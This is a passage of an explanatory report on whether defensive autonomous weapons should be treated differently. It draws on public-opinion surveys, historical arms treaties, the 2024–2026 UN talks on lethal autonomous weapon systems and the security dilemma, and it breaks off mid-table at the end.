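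Other surveys also suggest that purpose matters:

- In a global online survey from 2015, 56% of respondents said that nobody should develop or use lethal autonomous weapons, while 85% said that nobody should use them for offensive purposes, according to the 2025 review. Roughly three in ten therefore objected to offensive use without objecting to the weapons altogether.
- *Adopting AI* (2023) found that average support rose from 2.03 to 2.31 on its scale when respondents considered a situation of high importance to American national security. This tests how much is at stake, which isn't quite the same as defence, because a country might also attack first to protect an important interest.

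In *Morally opposed?*, Horowitz and Maxey (2026) used two national election surveys to separate people who object to autonomous weapons on principle from people whose views depend on the results. Moral conviction was common, and a defensive label is unlikely to sway someone who thinks a machine should never decide to kill. Protecting civilians was especially important to people whose views depended on results, so a gun that stops rockets falling on a town may appeal to them more than one that guards an ammunition store.

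In January 2026 Jungherr and colleagues surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States. They asked about six military uses of AI that varied in lethality and human control. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country. Respondents who thought AI was beneficial or held hawkish views were more supportive of military AI in general. The survey didn't compare defensive weapons with offensive ones. But respondents consistently preferred non-lethal uses, so they might accept an automatic gun that shoots only at drones because it kills nobody, whether or not its maker calls it defensive.

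Public support for autonomous weapons seems to depend less on who the enemy is than on the risk of hitting the wrong target. The Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* summarises an experiment that Rosendorf, Smetana, Vranka and Dahlmann ran in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. They varied what people were told about that risk and whether the enemy was a terrorist organisation or a hostile country. Information about the risk changed support in similar ways in all four countries, while the type of enemy had no significant effect. Buyers of the Super aEgis II reportedly also worried about hitting the wrong target.

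## Have earlier arms treaties separated defensive weapons from offensive ones?

Earlier arms treaties have not reliably separated defensive weapons from offensive ones. In 1932, about sixty governments tried to ban the most offensive weapons but couldn't agree which ones those were. Two later treaties avoided the problem. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited missile defences by number and location, and the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty banned anti-personnel mines regardless of what they were used to protect. Both were easier to apply, but the United States left the missile treaty and five European countries have left the mine treaty, citing their own defence.

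### The search for offensive weapons in 1932

The World Disarmament Conference opened in Geneva in February 1932 under the League of Nations. In April it approved "qualitative disarmament", which meant banning selected classes of weapon for every country or putting them under international control. According to the resolutions in Hansard (1932), the record of the British Parliament, technical commissions for land, sea and air would identify the weapons that were most offensive, most effective against national defence or most threatening to civilians. Ter Borg (1992), in *Reducing Offensive Capabilities*, writes that most delegates mainly wanted to rule out a lightning attack. If every army lost the weapons that break through defences and kept those that hold a line, surprise attacks would be less likely to succeed.

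The commissions reported in June. The League of Nations' *Conference for the Reduction and Limitation of Armaments* (1932), a volume of the conference's documents, records how delegations classified each weapon.

| Weapon | Offensive | Not specifically offensive | It depends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships | Italy, China | Britain, the United States, Japan, Australia | 17 delegations: offensive above a certain size |
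| Aircraft carriers | Japan, Germany, Italy, the Soviet Union and others | Britain, the United States | France: not offensive without bombers |
| Submarines | The United States, Brazil, the Soviet Union | France, Japan, Poland, Finland, Britain | Eight delegations: only large ones are offensive |
| Tanks | A large group, including the Soviet Union | None | Another large group: offensive from 20 to 25 tons; France: from 70 tons |
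| Military aircraft | Germany, Hungary, China, the Soviet Union | None | Seven delegations: nearly all are offensive above about 1,500 kg unladen |

Many of these answers suited the countries that gave them. The three leading naval powers found that battleships weren't offensive. Countries with smaller fleets defended the submarine, and several argued that abolishing it would widen the gap between weak and strong navies. Germany, which the Treaty of Versailles had barred from an air force, wanted to class all military aviation as offensive and lost the vote 22 to 7.

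Hugh Gibson, acting chairman of the American delegation, blamed politics for the experts' failure to define a tank. In a telegram to Washington, he reported that the defeated powers wanted to abolish every weapon they had lost, that France wanted no restriction on mechanised warfare, and that Britain feared limits on its lighter vehicles. Britain proposed treating armoured vehicles over 25 tons as offensive. France replied that only tanks of about 70 tons could attack permanent fortifications. Its own heaviest tank weighed about 69 tonnes, so few or none of its tanks would have counted as offensive under that threshold. Gibson was describing other countries' motives, and his own delegation wanted to abolish tanks, but the positions in the League's volume fit his account well.

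Defensive weapons were also technically hard to separate from offensive ones. France pointed out that a defender needs tanks to counterattack, and that the heaviest ones could serve as mobile fortresses behind their own lines. Italy and China thought submarines were defensive as long as other navies had battleships, but would become offensive if battleships disappeared. The Air Commission couldn't simply classify bombers as offensive, because several important countries used the same aeroplanes for bombing and scouting.

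Countries disagreed even about forts. Belgium called them purely defensive because they can't move. Italy replied that a border fort becomes offensive when the neighbouring country has none, since troops can gather behind it before an attack.

The experts found it easier to agree on what a weapon could do than on whether it was offensive. The Land Commission unanimously accepted that destroying the strongest permanent fortifications required guns larger than 320 millimetres. It couldn't agree on the calibre at which smaller guns began to threaten national defence, and different groups put the limit at about 100, 155 and 220 millimetres. The Naval Commission concluded that nearly all naval weapons were both offensive and defensive, and that separating them on technical grounds alone was very difficult, if not impossible.

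### A weapon without an operator

Naval contact mines came closest to what people now call autonomous weapons. Several delegations stressed that mines differ from other naval weapons because whoever lays them loses control of them.

A 1907 convention regulated naval mines partly by purpose, prohibiting navies from laying them off an enemy's coast "with the sole object of intercepting commercial navigation". A navy could presumably avoid the ban by claiming a second object, such as sinking warships. The convention also had technical rules, including one that unanchored mines must become harmless within an hour after whoever laid them lost control of them. The Naval Commission found that the rules as a whole hadn't prevented great loss of life among non-combatants in the First World War. This is evidence against rules based on purpose, but it doesn't show that technical rules work much better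 in a long war.

In 1932 several delegations wanted to classify mines by location instead, treating those near a country's own coast as defensive and those farther out as offensive. France and Romania suggested drawing the line at the range of modern ships' guns, which Germany thought was too far out. Britain and the Netherlands wanted the restriction to cover the "open sea". A rule based on location would have been easier to apply than a test of motive, but governments still had to agree on the boundary.

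### From purpose to tonnage

In July 1932 the conference resolved that a main aim was "to reduce the means of attack". But the measures it listed relied mostly on things people could count or measure: the tonnage of tanks, the calibre of guns, and the number and characteristics of aircraft. It left the numerical limits to be set later.

One provision was meant to identify defensive guns by a physical feature, being fixed in place. It allowed coastal guns to be larger than mobile ones, because a fixed gun can't join an invasion. But the Land Commission's experts had warned that an army could make a fixed gun mobile within a few hours if it had suitable mounts ready, or in two or three months without preparation. The resolution therefore allowed the different limits only if there was an effective way to prevent rapid conversion.

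The conference never produced a treaty. Germany walked out in October 1933, and the talks ended the following June. Ter Borg blames the major powers' military experts, who she says refused to fully accept the distinction because they wanted to save a handful of experimental tanks. But the delegates had already turned to measurable limits and still couldn't agree on the numbers, so bad definitions can't be the whole explanation. For submarines, the proposed thresholds ranged from 250 tons (Britain) to 1,200 tons (Portugal), and Japan wanted a maximum of at least 2,000.

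Numerical limits had worked better between the naval powers. Under earlier treaties, Britain, the United States and Japan had limited each new battleship to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns, without needing to agree on whether battleships were offensive.

### A treaty against defences

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972, restricted a weapon because it was defensive. According to the State Department, effective limits on missile defences would help curb competition in offensive missiles and make nuclear war less likely.

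Suppose a country believes it must be able to land 200 warheads on its rival to deter an attack. If the rival builds a defence that stops half the incoming warheads, the country needs 400. The rival may then enlarge its defence, and the country may build still more warheads. Each side could honestly call its interceptors defensive while making the other feel less safe.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty defined an ABM system by its purpose, which was "to counter strategic ballistic missiles or their elements in flight trajectory". Its definition of an interceptor covered missiles "constructed and deployed for an ABM role" and also those "of a type tested in an ABM mode", according to the text from the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library. The testing criterion mattered because the other side could watch a missile test but could only guess at a designer's intentions.

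The treaty allowed each country two sites, one protecting its capital and one protecting a base for long-range missiles (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2017). Each site could have no more than 100 interceptors and 100 launchers, and the two had to be at least 1,300 kilometres apart so that they couldn't combine into a regional defence. A 1974 protocol reduced the allowance to one site. The treaty also banned systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land launchers. Each side used its own satellites and other surveillance to check compliance, and a joint commission dealt with disputes.

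The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty's rule on radar location was useful because it didn't depend on a radar's stated purpose. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward, since an inland radar could help run a national missile defence. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia, and said it was for tracking objects in space. The United States could object to the radar's location without disproving that claim, and in 1989 the Soviet government admitted the violation.

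The word "strategic" was harder to apply. By the 1990s the United States was developing defences against shorter-range missiles, and the two sides disagreed about which of these defences the treaty covered. In 1997 they negotiated a partial answer based on the speed and range of the target missiles used in tests, but it never took effect.

President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal on 13 December 2001, and the United States left the treaty on 13 June 2002, according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*. The treaty permitted withdrawal on six months' notice if a country judged that its supreme interests were in jeopardy. Bush gave a defensive reason, arguing that the treaty stopped the United States from developing protection against missiles from terrorists and hostile smaller states. The treaty's limits had been clear enough to apply for almost 30 years, but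 the United States could still withdraw when its government no longer wanted them.

### The refusal of an exception for Korea

In 1997 the United States asked for an exception to a ban on anti-personnel mines on the ground that it was defending an ally. On 18 August, just before the final session in Oslo, it announced that it would join the Canadian-led talks on the ban. According to Leklem's *U.S. To Join 'Ottawa Process'; Will Seek Changes to Treaty*, it wanted to keep using and stockpiling mines in Korea. It also wanted mines redefined to allow some American anti-tank systems with anti-personnel capabilities.

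In his case for the Korean mines, President Bill Clinton said that American and South Korean troops faced more than a million North Korean soldiers across the dividing line, according to RFE/RL's *Clinton Explains Land Mine Decision* (1997). Mines could slow an invasion while reinforcements arrived. Few weapons fit the idea of a defensive posture better than a minefield on one's own side of a border.

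The other governments refused. According to the Arms Control Association, American negotiators eventually dropped the Korean exception and asked instead for a nine-year delay, which would still have let them stockpile mines in Korea. When this and later proposals failed, the Americans withdrew from the talks. Lloyd Axworthy, Canada's foreign minister, said that supporters of the ban "were not prepared to pay any price" for American participation.

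Negotiators had several reasons to refuse the exceptions to the land mine ban that the United States wanted. African states, about a third of the participants, insisted on an immediate and unambiguous ban, according to the Acronym Institute. They included some of the countries worst affected by mines. The United States also wanted to keep "smart" mines, which switch themselves off or self-destruct after a set time, but the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Prevails on Land Mines but Takes Heavy Fire* reported that negotiators were reluctant to exempt an expensive and mainly American weapon while forbidding poorer countries to use cheap ones. An exception for Korea would also have been hard to limit to Korea, since most countries with a hostile neighbour could make a similar argument.

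The treaty defines an anti-personnel mine as one "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person" and capable of injuring or killing someone. The definition applies regardless of who lays the mine, where or why. An explosive charge that a soldier fires after seeing an intruder falls outside the definition, but the same charge with a tripwire falls within it. This distinction is very close to the one between operator approval and autonomous fire, and it applies equally to attackers and defenders.

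Some important countries stayed out of the treaty as a result. The United States never joined, and neither had South Korea by 2022, according to Landmine Monitor's *Korea, Republic of*. In 2014 the American government decided to follow the treaty's main prohibitions everywhere except Korea, as the Stimson Center's *US Announces Important New Landmines Policy* explains. This was the exception that other governments had refused to put in the treaty. Later administrations have changed the American policy more than once.

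### Why five countries left the mine ban

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the treaty in December 2025, and Finland followed on 10 January 2026. Poland's withdrawal took effect on 20 February 2026, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). All five countries border Russia and cited a worse security situation.

Finland had joined the mine ban treaty only in 2012, when its border with Russia was just as long. *Från umbärlig till nödvändig*, a report by the Swedish defence research agency FOI, attributes Finland's change of mind mainly to new assessments of Russian strategy and tactics after the experience of Ukraine. Finnish and American politics also played a part, as did Finland's population and economy. The mines' defensive purpose did not change, so it can't by itself explain why Finland gave them up and then wanted them back.

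Finland plans to buy a million anti-personnel mines for about €100 million, with deliveries due by 2028, according to The Moscow Times' *Финляндия закупит миллион противопехотных мин* (2026). Finnish leaders have said that the mines will stay in storage in peacetime. Overton (2026), in *Finland’s plan to acquire one million landmines*, warns of the danger to civilians. A minefield laid to stop an invasion can still kill a farmer years after the threat has passed.

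Ukraine says it has "suspended" the treaty for the duration of the war, but Canada, the UN and legal experts say the treaty doesn't allow suspension, as Global Rift reports. Withdrawing wouldn't release Ukraine immediately either, because a country that is at war when its six months' notice ends remains bound until the war is over.

The refusal to make an exception for defence may have contributed to these departures. With such an exception, Finland might have stayed and kept its minefields. But almost any government could have claimed the same exception, so the treaty would have kept more members but restricted them much less.

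### Can a limit based on purpose work?

Limits based on observable features have been easier to apply than limits based on purpose, because an observer can count launchers, weigh a tank or test what sets off a mine. They have not necessarily been easier to agree on or preserve. Governments could not agree on a maximum tank weight in 1932, and the United States later withdrew from the ABM Treaty.

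The best counterexample is the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, which counts toxic chemicals as weapons unless a country intends them for a permitted purpose, such as protection against chemical attack. A defence laboratory can therefore make a small amount of nerve agent to test gas masks. Countries have largely respected the limits of this defensive exception. Syria used chemical weapons after joining, but it denied the attacks instead of presenting them as protective research.

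The exception also requires that the types and quantities of chemicals fit the stated purpose. A country can have no more than one tonne in total of the most dangerous ones, and international inspectors visit the places that make them.

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has a similar exception for protective work, but it sets no fixed quantity and requires no routine inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built an enormous biological weapons programme, which Russia's president acknowledged in 1992. The comparison is imperfect because germs multiply, so a weight limit would mean less. Still, it suggests that a defensive exception can work if outsiders have some way to check it.

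This is a problem for rules on autonomous weapons even if governments define the weapons by capability instead of purpose, as the UN talks did. A ship gun that waits for a sailor's approval looks the same from a satellite as one that fires by itself, and a crew can change the mode in a moment. Limits on range, location or the number of launchers would be much easier to check, but they don't determine whether a person approves each shot.

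## How did the UN talks on autonomous weapons deal with defensive systems?

The negotiators kept defensive weapons inside their definition of an autonomous weapon. In September 2026, after three years of drafting, they agreed on a definition that depends on what a weapon can do, regardless of why it was built. A ship gun that can find and shoot at missiles by itself therefore counts. The definition doesn't ban the gun. Most of the accompanying rules only set conditions on its use, and governments haven't decided whether those rules will be binding.

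### A text that any state could block

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols for weapons such as blinding lasers. It has 128 parties, including all the major military powers, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. Its Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has discussed lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) since 2017. In 2023 the parties asked the group to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", so the group had to write the rules before anyone decided whether they would go into a treaty or a voluntary code.

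The group works by consensus, so a single state can block a text. This gave equal leverage to governments that wanted to exempt their missile defences from new rules and to those that saw such an exemption as a loophole.

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, introduced a draft known as the rolling text in 2024 and revised it until it became part of the final report. He told a later conference that the group had held 30 days of formal meetings over three years, according to a UN transcript. He also convened many informal consultations. Egypt and Türkiye were the only states that submitted working papers in 2026, according to the list kept by UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office. Speeches are therefore the main public evidence of what each government wanted, and they don't cover what delegates said in the informal consultations.

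### Ways to leave defensive weapons out

A definition of autonomous weapons can exclude ship guns without using the word "defensive". Several proposals could have had that effect, whether or not their sponsors intended it.

On 3 March 2025, Germany's delegate asked to add the word "further" to the definition, so that it would cover weapons that act "without further intervention by a human user", according to the United Nations' *2nd Meeting* (2025), a transcript of one session. In Germany's view, an autonomous weapon was one completely removed from human control after activation. This would have excluded Phalanx, which a sailor can override during an engagement, and most other operator-supervised weapons. By the group's last week, Germany was arguing that the definition should be "broader rather than too narrow", according to another transcript from the United Nations (2026).

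Israel wanted the definition limited to weapons that "independently" identify, select and then engage targets. Its delegate was worried that a broader definition would cover homing missiles, which people launch toward a particular target and which then find it by its signal. He said these missiles have existed for decades and "raise no real issue of autonomy". He also wanted to separate autonomous weapons from automated ones, such as precision-guided munitions. He didn't mention air defence in that speech, but a government could easily extend the argument to Phalanx, which is also decades old and applies a fixed series of checks on speed and course.

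A related dispute concerned the word "identify". To the ICRC, identifying means drawing up a target profile or a list of possible targets, and selecting means matching a particular object to that profile or list. People usually do the identifying in advance. If a weapon had to do both by itself to count as autonomous, a gun could fall outside the definition just because engineers had programmed its target profile. Sierra Leone objected to requiring both for this reason. The ICRC asked the states that favoured the requirement whether there were particular systems they wanted to exclude.

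Israel, India and the United States wanted to keep the definition focused on lethal weapons, and in the last week South Korea proposed adding "lethal force" or causing a person's death to the definition's opening sentence. A gun that shoots down missiles normally kills nobody, so a definition limited to weapons that kill might have left it out. South Korea didn't make that argument, and it wanted to keep a separate clause covering uses that kill nobody. Panama responded to the broader idea of focusing on lethal weapons by saying that the laws of war protect civilians from injury as well as death, and protect civilian objects too. Stop Killer Robots, the campaign coalition, argued that lethality is an effect of a weapon and not one of its characteristics.

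Sierra Leone feared that the phrase "integrated combination" would exclude weapons whose parts are in different places, as those of modern air defences often are. The group later settled on "functionally integrated", which fits a networked defence better because the parts need only work together.

A definition based on purpose would have been the most direct way to exempt defensive systems. A navy could have argued that its gun was designed to protect a ship, or that the gun's primary function was to destroy missiles, and either argument might have exempted the gun from the rules. In the last week of the talks, Ireland opposed adding a reference to design, which it called "another loophole" that would narrow the scope further. (The transcript garbles the exact phrase Ireland was rejecting.)

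### How the drafts changed

| Version | What changed for defensive systems |
|---|---|
| Rolling text debated in March 2025 | Restricted use to objects that are military objectives by nature |
| Rolling text of 18 December 2025 | Left open the exclusion of some systems; restricted use to "military objects" |
| Draft report of 7 July 2026 | Moved the definition to paragraph 25; no longer restricted use to military objectives by nature |
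| Revised draft of 3 September 2026 | Dropped a paragraph against making or stockpiling weapons that can't comply with the laws of war |
| Final report of 4 September 2026 | Defined the weapons by capability; dropped references to design, development, predictability and reliability |

The December version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) characterised an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. Israel had wanted this strict test, which requires all three functions. But the next line made it much less strict by adding that a weapon still counts if a human sets the parameters of its targets. The definition therefore covered Phalanx despite its pre-set limits on target speed.

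The same draft left room for "the possible exclusion of certain types of systems" without naming any types. Governments that wanted an exemption for missile defence and governments that planned to refuse one could both accept this wording and raise the matter later, though it gave neither side what it wanted.

In den Bosch issued another rolling text on 5 June 2026, then put the elements into a draft report on 7 July. The revised draft of 3 September removed the paragraph that told states not to make, acquire, stockpile or transfer weapons that could never comply with the laws of war. The December version of that paragraph had included something close to a defensive exception, which let states keep such weapons for training and "the development of countermeasures", but only in the minimum quantity necessary. The Chemical Weapons Convention's exception for protective research likewise allows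 a purpose and limits the amount. Norway called the remaining text a "razor-thin landing zone". Cuba, Chile, New Zealand and the Philippines regretted losing the paragraph, according to a transcript from the United Nations (2026), though they were concerned about the prohibition, not the exception.

The draft lost more text in the final hours of the talks. On 3 September Peru was still praising its requirements that weapons be reliable, predictable and traceable. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), the report that the group adopted the next day had none of these words. Human Rights Watch blamed Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text. The adopted report also dropped the draft's references to the design and development of weapons. Austria complained afterwards that a few delegations had proposed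 some fundamental changes at the last minute.

These deletions matter for defensive weapons because crews can't correct every fault that engineers leave in a system. In 2003, a Patriot system mistook a British jet for an anti-radar missile because its criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad. A rule that covers only use would apply to the crew that leaves such a system in automatic mode, but not to the engineers who wrote the criteria. The final report still contains a paragraph on legal reviews of weapons, which could catch some faults of this kind before a war.

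### What paragraph 25 covers

On 4 September, a few hours before the group adopted its report, in den Bosch read out the understandings behind paragraph 25. He said the definition depends on "what a system is capable of doing," not on its design purpose or primary function. The group had considered proposals framed in terms of purpose or function but had not adopted them.

These words come from a United Nations transcript made by speech-recognition software. The UN doesn't treat it as an official record, and individual words may be wrong. But in den Bosch made the point about capability several times in a row, so it is unlikely to be a transcription error.

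Stating an understanding is also weaker than writing it into the paragraph, and he didn't name the states behind the rejected proposals. When he invited comments, only Türkiye spoke, and it didn't dispute his account. States may still have accepted the words while reading them differently. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a legal analysis on EJIL: Talk!, is subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?"

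The definition covers a ship's gun that can fire automatically at any fast object approaching the ship. It excludes a shoulder-fired missile that merely homes in on the particular helicopter a soldier aimed at, because the soldier rather than the weapon selects the target. Both weapons could be protecting the same harbour.

The definition depends on what a weapon can do, so a gun with an automatic mode seems to remain covered even when its crew has switched that mode off. The Super aEgis II sentry would count as an autonomous weapon, although its buyers reportedly all chose the setting in which an operator fires. American rules are more lenient, since the Pentagon can exempt a weapon from senior review if it intends to use it only with an operator choosing the targets. The UN approach prevents a weapon from being exempted because of a setting that its crew can change in seconds. It also makes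 the old dispute over whether South Korea's SGR-A1 ever had an automatic firing mode more important, since even a hidden mode would bring the robot under the rules.

The definition excludes only attacks in which people have already determined a specific target or a "specific group of targets". In den Bosch gave the example of a particular formation that military personnel have identified. A class of targets isn't a specific group if the weapon decides which members of the class to hit. If an officer sees six missiles on a radar screen and orders the ship's defences to destroy those six, the attack is probably excluded, but it isn't if the officer leaves the defences on automatic overnight against any missile that might arrive.

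The exclusion depends on what people did before a given attack, so it fits awkwardly with a test based on capability. The officer's air-defence system has the same capabilities in both cases. In den Bosch said only that the two sentences should be "read together and consistently", which leaves room for argument about whether the exclusion covers a capable weapon that its crew uses in a limited way.

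Brazil, Pakistan and Ireland objected to the exclusion for a different reason. Ireland explained that an operator's judgment about a target becomes less reliable the longer a weapon operates and the farther it travels. Brazil proposed tying the exclusion to the time and circumstances of the attack. This matters little for a ship gun that finishes its engagement within seconds of the officer's order, but much more for a loitering munition that could reach a tank formation an hour after the crew last saw the tanks.

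Bangladesh and the ICRC also wanted to change "specific group of targets" to "group of specific targets". The first phrase might cover every vehicle in a valley, while the second would require someone to have picked each one. South Korea and Spain thought the extra precision was unnecessary. The chair's explanation partly addressed the concern, but a formation can still contain vehicles that nobody has looked at individually.

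In den Bosch also addressed lethality in the statement, saying that a weapon's capability governs the manner of engagement too. New Zealand had asked for this kind of understanding if the group wrote lethality into the opening sentence, so that a weapon able to kill would count even when it was destroying an object. A gun firing at an uncrewed missile therefore falls within the definition, but a jammer that couldn't kill anyone is a harder case.

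### Türkiye and self-protection

Türkiye came closest to saying on the record that defensive autonomy is allowed. Its delegate said that paragraph 36(d), a provision on human control, still lets a weapon perform some functions by itself, including self-protection and navigation, as long as a person has approved the limits of its mission beforehand.

The December draft asked states to ensure that a weapon couldn't significantly change its own mission parameters without human involvement. Suppose an operator sends an armed drone along a route and someone fires a missile at it. If the drone turns away and releases decoys, it has arguably changed its mission by itself. If it fires back at the launcher, it has also used force against a target that nobody chose. Under Türkiye's reading, both responses could be acceptable if somebody had authorised them before take-off.

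This claim is narrower than an exemption for defensive weapons, because the drone would remain inside the definition and a human would still have to set the parameters in advance. But "self-protection" could cover a lot if those parameters were broad. A commander might authorise a drone to destroy any radar that could threaten it, and hunting radars across a whole region could then count as self-protection.

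The chair agreed to Türkiye's request to put the statement in the meeting record, but that doesn't make it the group's interpretation or bind anyone else. Türkiye also said that references to human control don't require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use, and that the report creates no new legal obligations. It opposed using the group's work as the basis for a binding treaty.

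### Why inclusion is not prohibition

The group took a two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons or uses and set conditions on the rest. In March 2025 the ICRC relied on this when it argued for a broad definition, pointing out that a weapon covered by the definition isn't necessarily prohibited.

A frigate with its gun on automatic illustrates how the tiers in the December text would work. The prohibitions cover weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering, or otherwise have no lawful use. An anti-missile gun is none of these. States also may not use autonomous weapons if they can't anticipate and limit the weapons' effects as the laws of war require "in the circumstances of their use". The frigate's crew can probably meet that standard on an empty stretch of ocean. They might not meet it under a busy airline route with faulty identification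 equipment, and the gun would then be off limits until conditions changed.

The remaining measures set conditions on the gun's use. The navy should limit which types of targets the gun can engage by itself, as well as where, for how long and how many times it can do so. The crew should understand the gun's capabilities and limits and be able to deactivate it in time. Lawyers should review the gun again if engineers modify it in a way that significantly affects how it finds targets, as the camera that added speedboats and helicopters to Phalanx's target list presumably did.

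A well-run navy already does most of this, so it might have to change little if its systems were included. A government could still want its missile defences excluded, because a later treaty might impose stricter rules on everything inside the definition. Russia told the preparatory meeting for the November conference that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions. It also wanted to let each state choose its own methods of human control.

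The case for including defensive systems seems stronger. Air-defence systems have a long record of mistaken attacks on friendly and civilian aircraft, and many of the proposed conditions address the causes of those accidents, including poor training and misplaced trust in software. Excluding defensive systems would have exempted the weapons with the best-documented need for these conditions. The opposing argument is that such weapons are familiar and have saved many lives, which is a good reason not to ban them but a weak reason to exempt them from testing and training.

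### The ICRC's two limits on targets

The ICRC endorsed the July draft as a sufficient basis for treaty negotiations but thought two essential limits were missing. In August, its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed exact wording for both.

One proposed rule would prohibit autonomous weapons that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile otherwise represents people. The wording closely follows the definition in the 1997 treaty on anti-personnel mines. The ICRC found it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of unlawful attacks, including on soldiers who were wounded or surrendering. It also warned that police and other security forces might start using them and armed groups could acquire them.

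The other would restrict autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. The ICRC gave the example of a civilian bus, which is a lawful target while an army uses it to carry troops but may be back in ordinary service by the time a weapon strikes it. Stop Killer Robots (2025) supported the same limit on technical grounds, arguing that sensors can recognise tanks and munitions far more easily than lawful human targets.

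This second limit had been in earlier drafts. The version that states debated in March 2025 referred to military objectives by nature. The December version used the phrase "military objects" and added that states should confine the weapon to a defined perimeter. The ICRC cites the December passage as an example of the limit it wants, but "military objects" is looser, since someone could call the bus a military object while troops are riding in it. By July this looser limit had also been removed, and it is unclear which states wanted that.

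Neither proposal depends on whether a weapon is used to attack or defend, and together they would affect some defensive weapons more than others. The table assumes that every weapon except the last chooses its own target.

| Weapon and target | Inside paragraph 25? | Ban on targeting people | Limit to military objectives by nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship gun firing at an anti-ship missile | Yes | Allowed | Allowed |
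| Ship gun firing at a civilian speedboat packed with explosives | Yes | Probably allowed, because the boat is the target | Probably forbidden, because the boat is military only through its use |
| Turret firing at a commercial drone that carries a grenade | Yes | Allowed | Disputable |
| Border sentry firing at a person | Yes | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Shoulder-fired missile homing in on a helicopter the soldier chose | No | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |

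The ICRC's limit to military objectives by nature would be much stricter than the American condition that an exempt defensive weapon must target materiel, which includes fishing boats and airliners. But the ICRC's limit could make defending against drones harder, since many attackers use commercial models. A drone fitted with a bomb might count as a weapon by nature or as a civilian object in temporary military use, and a turret may not be able to detect the bomb. Negotiators could solve this by explicitly adding armed drones to the list. Otherwise an operator would have to approve each shot, which is hard when many drones arrive at once.

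The ban on targeting people would most clearly affect border sentries. The current practice is for an operator to fire the weapon, and the ban would make that a legal requirement. Neither proposal appears to be in the final report.

### What states agreed in November 2026

The GGE recommended that the CCW's Seventh Review Conference endorse the set of elements and decide by consensus how the group should continue. The dispute then moved from the definition to the mandate.

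Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama asked for treaty negotiations. Their plan allowed 25 days of talks in 2027 and required a draft protocol the same year (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). The plan contained no specific prohibitions and would have built on the elements the group had agreed in September. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador in charge of the subject at the conference, proposed a slower version, with 15 days of talks in each of 2027 and 2028 and a draft protocol by the end. On 29 October, less than three weeks before the conference opened, 163 countries had voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

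Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, but they couldn't carry a decision in Geneva. The talks ran through the night and ended just before 5 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, after Russian objections, according to a Guardian report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Russia maintained that existing law was enough and cited its earlier paper arguing that the group had to balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.

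The conference instead gave the group 2027 and 2028 "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument, meaning to work out its text. Governments will decide afterwards whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called this a significant step forward. The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. News reports were also divided. One described a collapse, while AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), published in The New Indian Express, described a path toward an agreement.

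The mandate also leaves time to reopen the question of defensive systems. Paragraph 25(c) makes the definition "without prejudice" to future understandings, so a state can still propose an exclusion for missile defences in 2027 or 2028. The exclusion would need the consent of every other party, including those that have just refused to define these weapons by their purpose. The ICRC's limits on targets would also need every party's consent.

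## Do defensive systems limit escalation?

Defensive systems sometimes limit escalation, but the evidence is sparse and mixed. Intercepting attacks saves lives, which gives the defending government less reason to retaliate. It can also make that government more willing to attack, or lead its enemies to build more missiles. A rival may not accept that the system is defensive. Russia and China describe Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, as part of a capability for a nuclear first strike.

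### The security dilemma

Many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe, so both sides can feel threatened even when neither wants a war. The political scientist Jervis explored this problem in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). Britain, for example, needed a navy strong enough to protect its imports, but a navy that strong could also threaten any country with a coast, colonies or valuable trade.

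Jervis argued that the security dilemma eases under two conditions. One is that defence has the advantage, meaning it is easier to hold territory than to take it. He suggested asking how much a state must spend to offset each dollar its rival spends on offensive forces. If the answer is well under a dollar, an arms race tends to die down, because each side can respond with a smaller increase than the one that worried it. He also asked whether it is better to strike first or wait. In 1914 European leaders hurried to mobilise because they thought it was better to strike first, but the war soon showed that trenches and machine guns favoured the defender.

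The other condition is that states can tell defensive forces from offensive ones. A peaceful state can then arm itself without alarming its neighbours, and they get some warning if it starts buying weapons for an attack. Jervis combined the two conditions into four possible worlds.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive forces look alike** | Very dangerous: peaceful states arm and act like aggressors | The dilemma remains, but states can often all be fairly secure |
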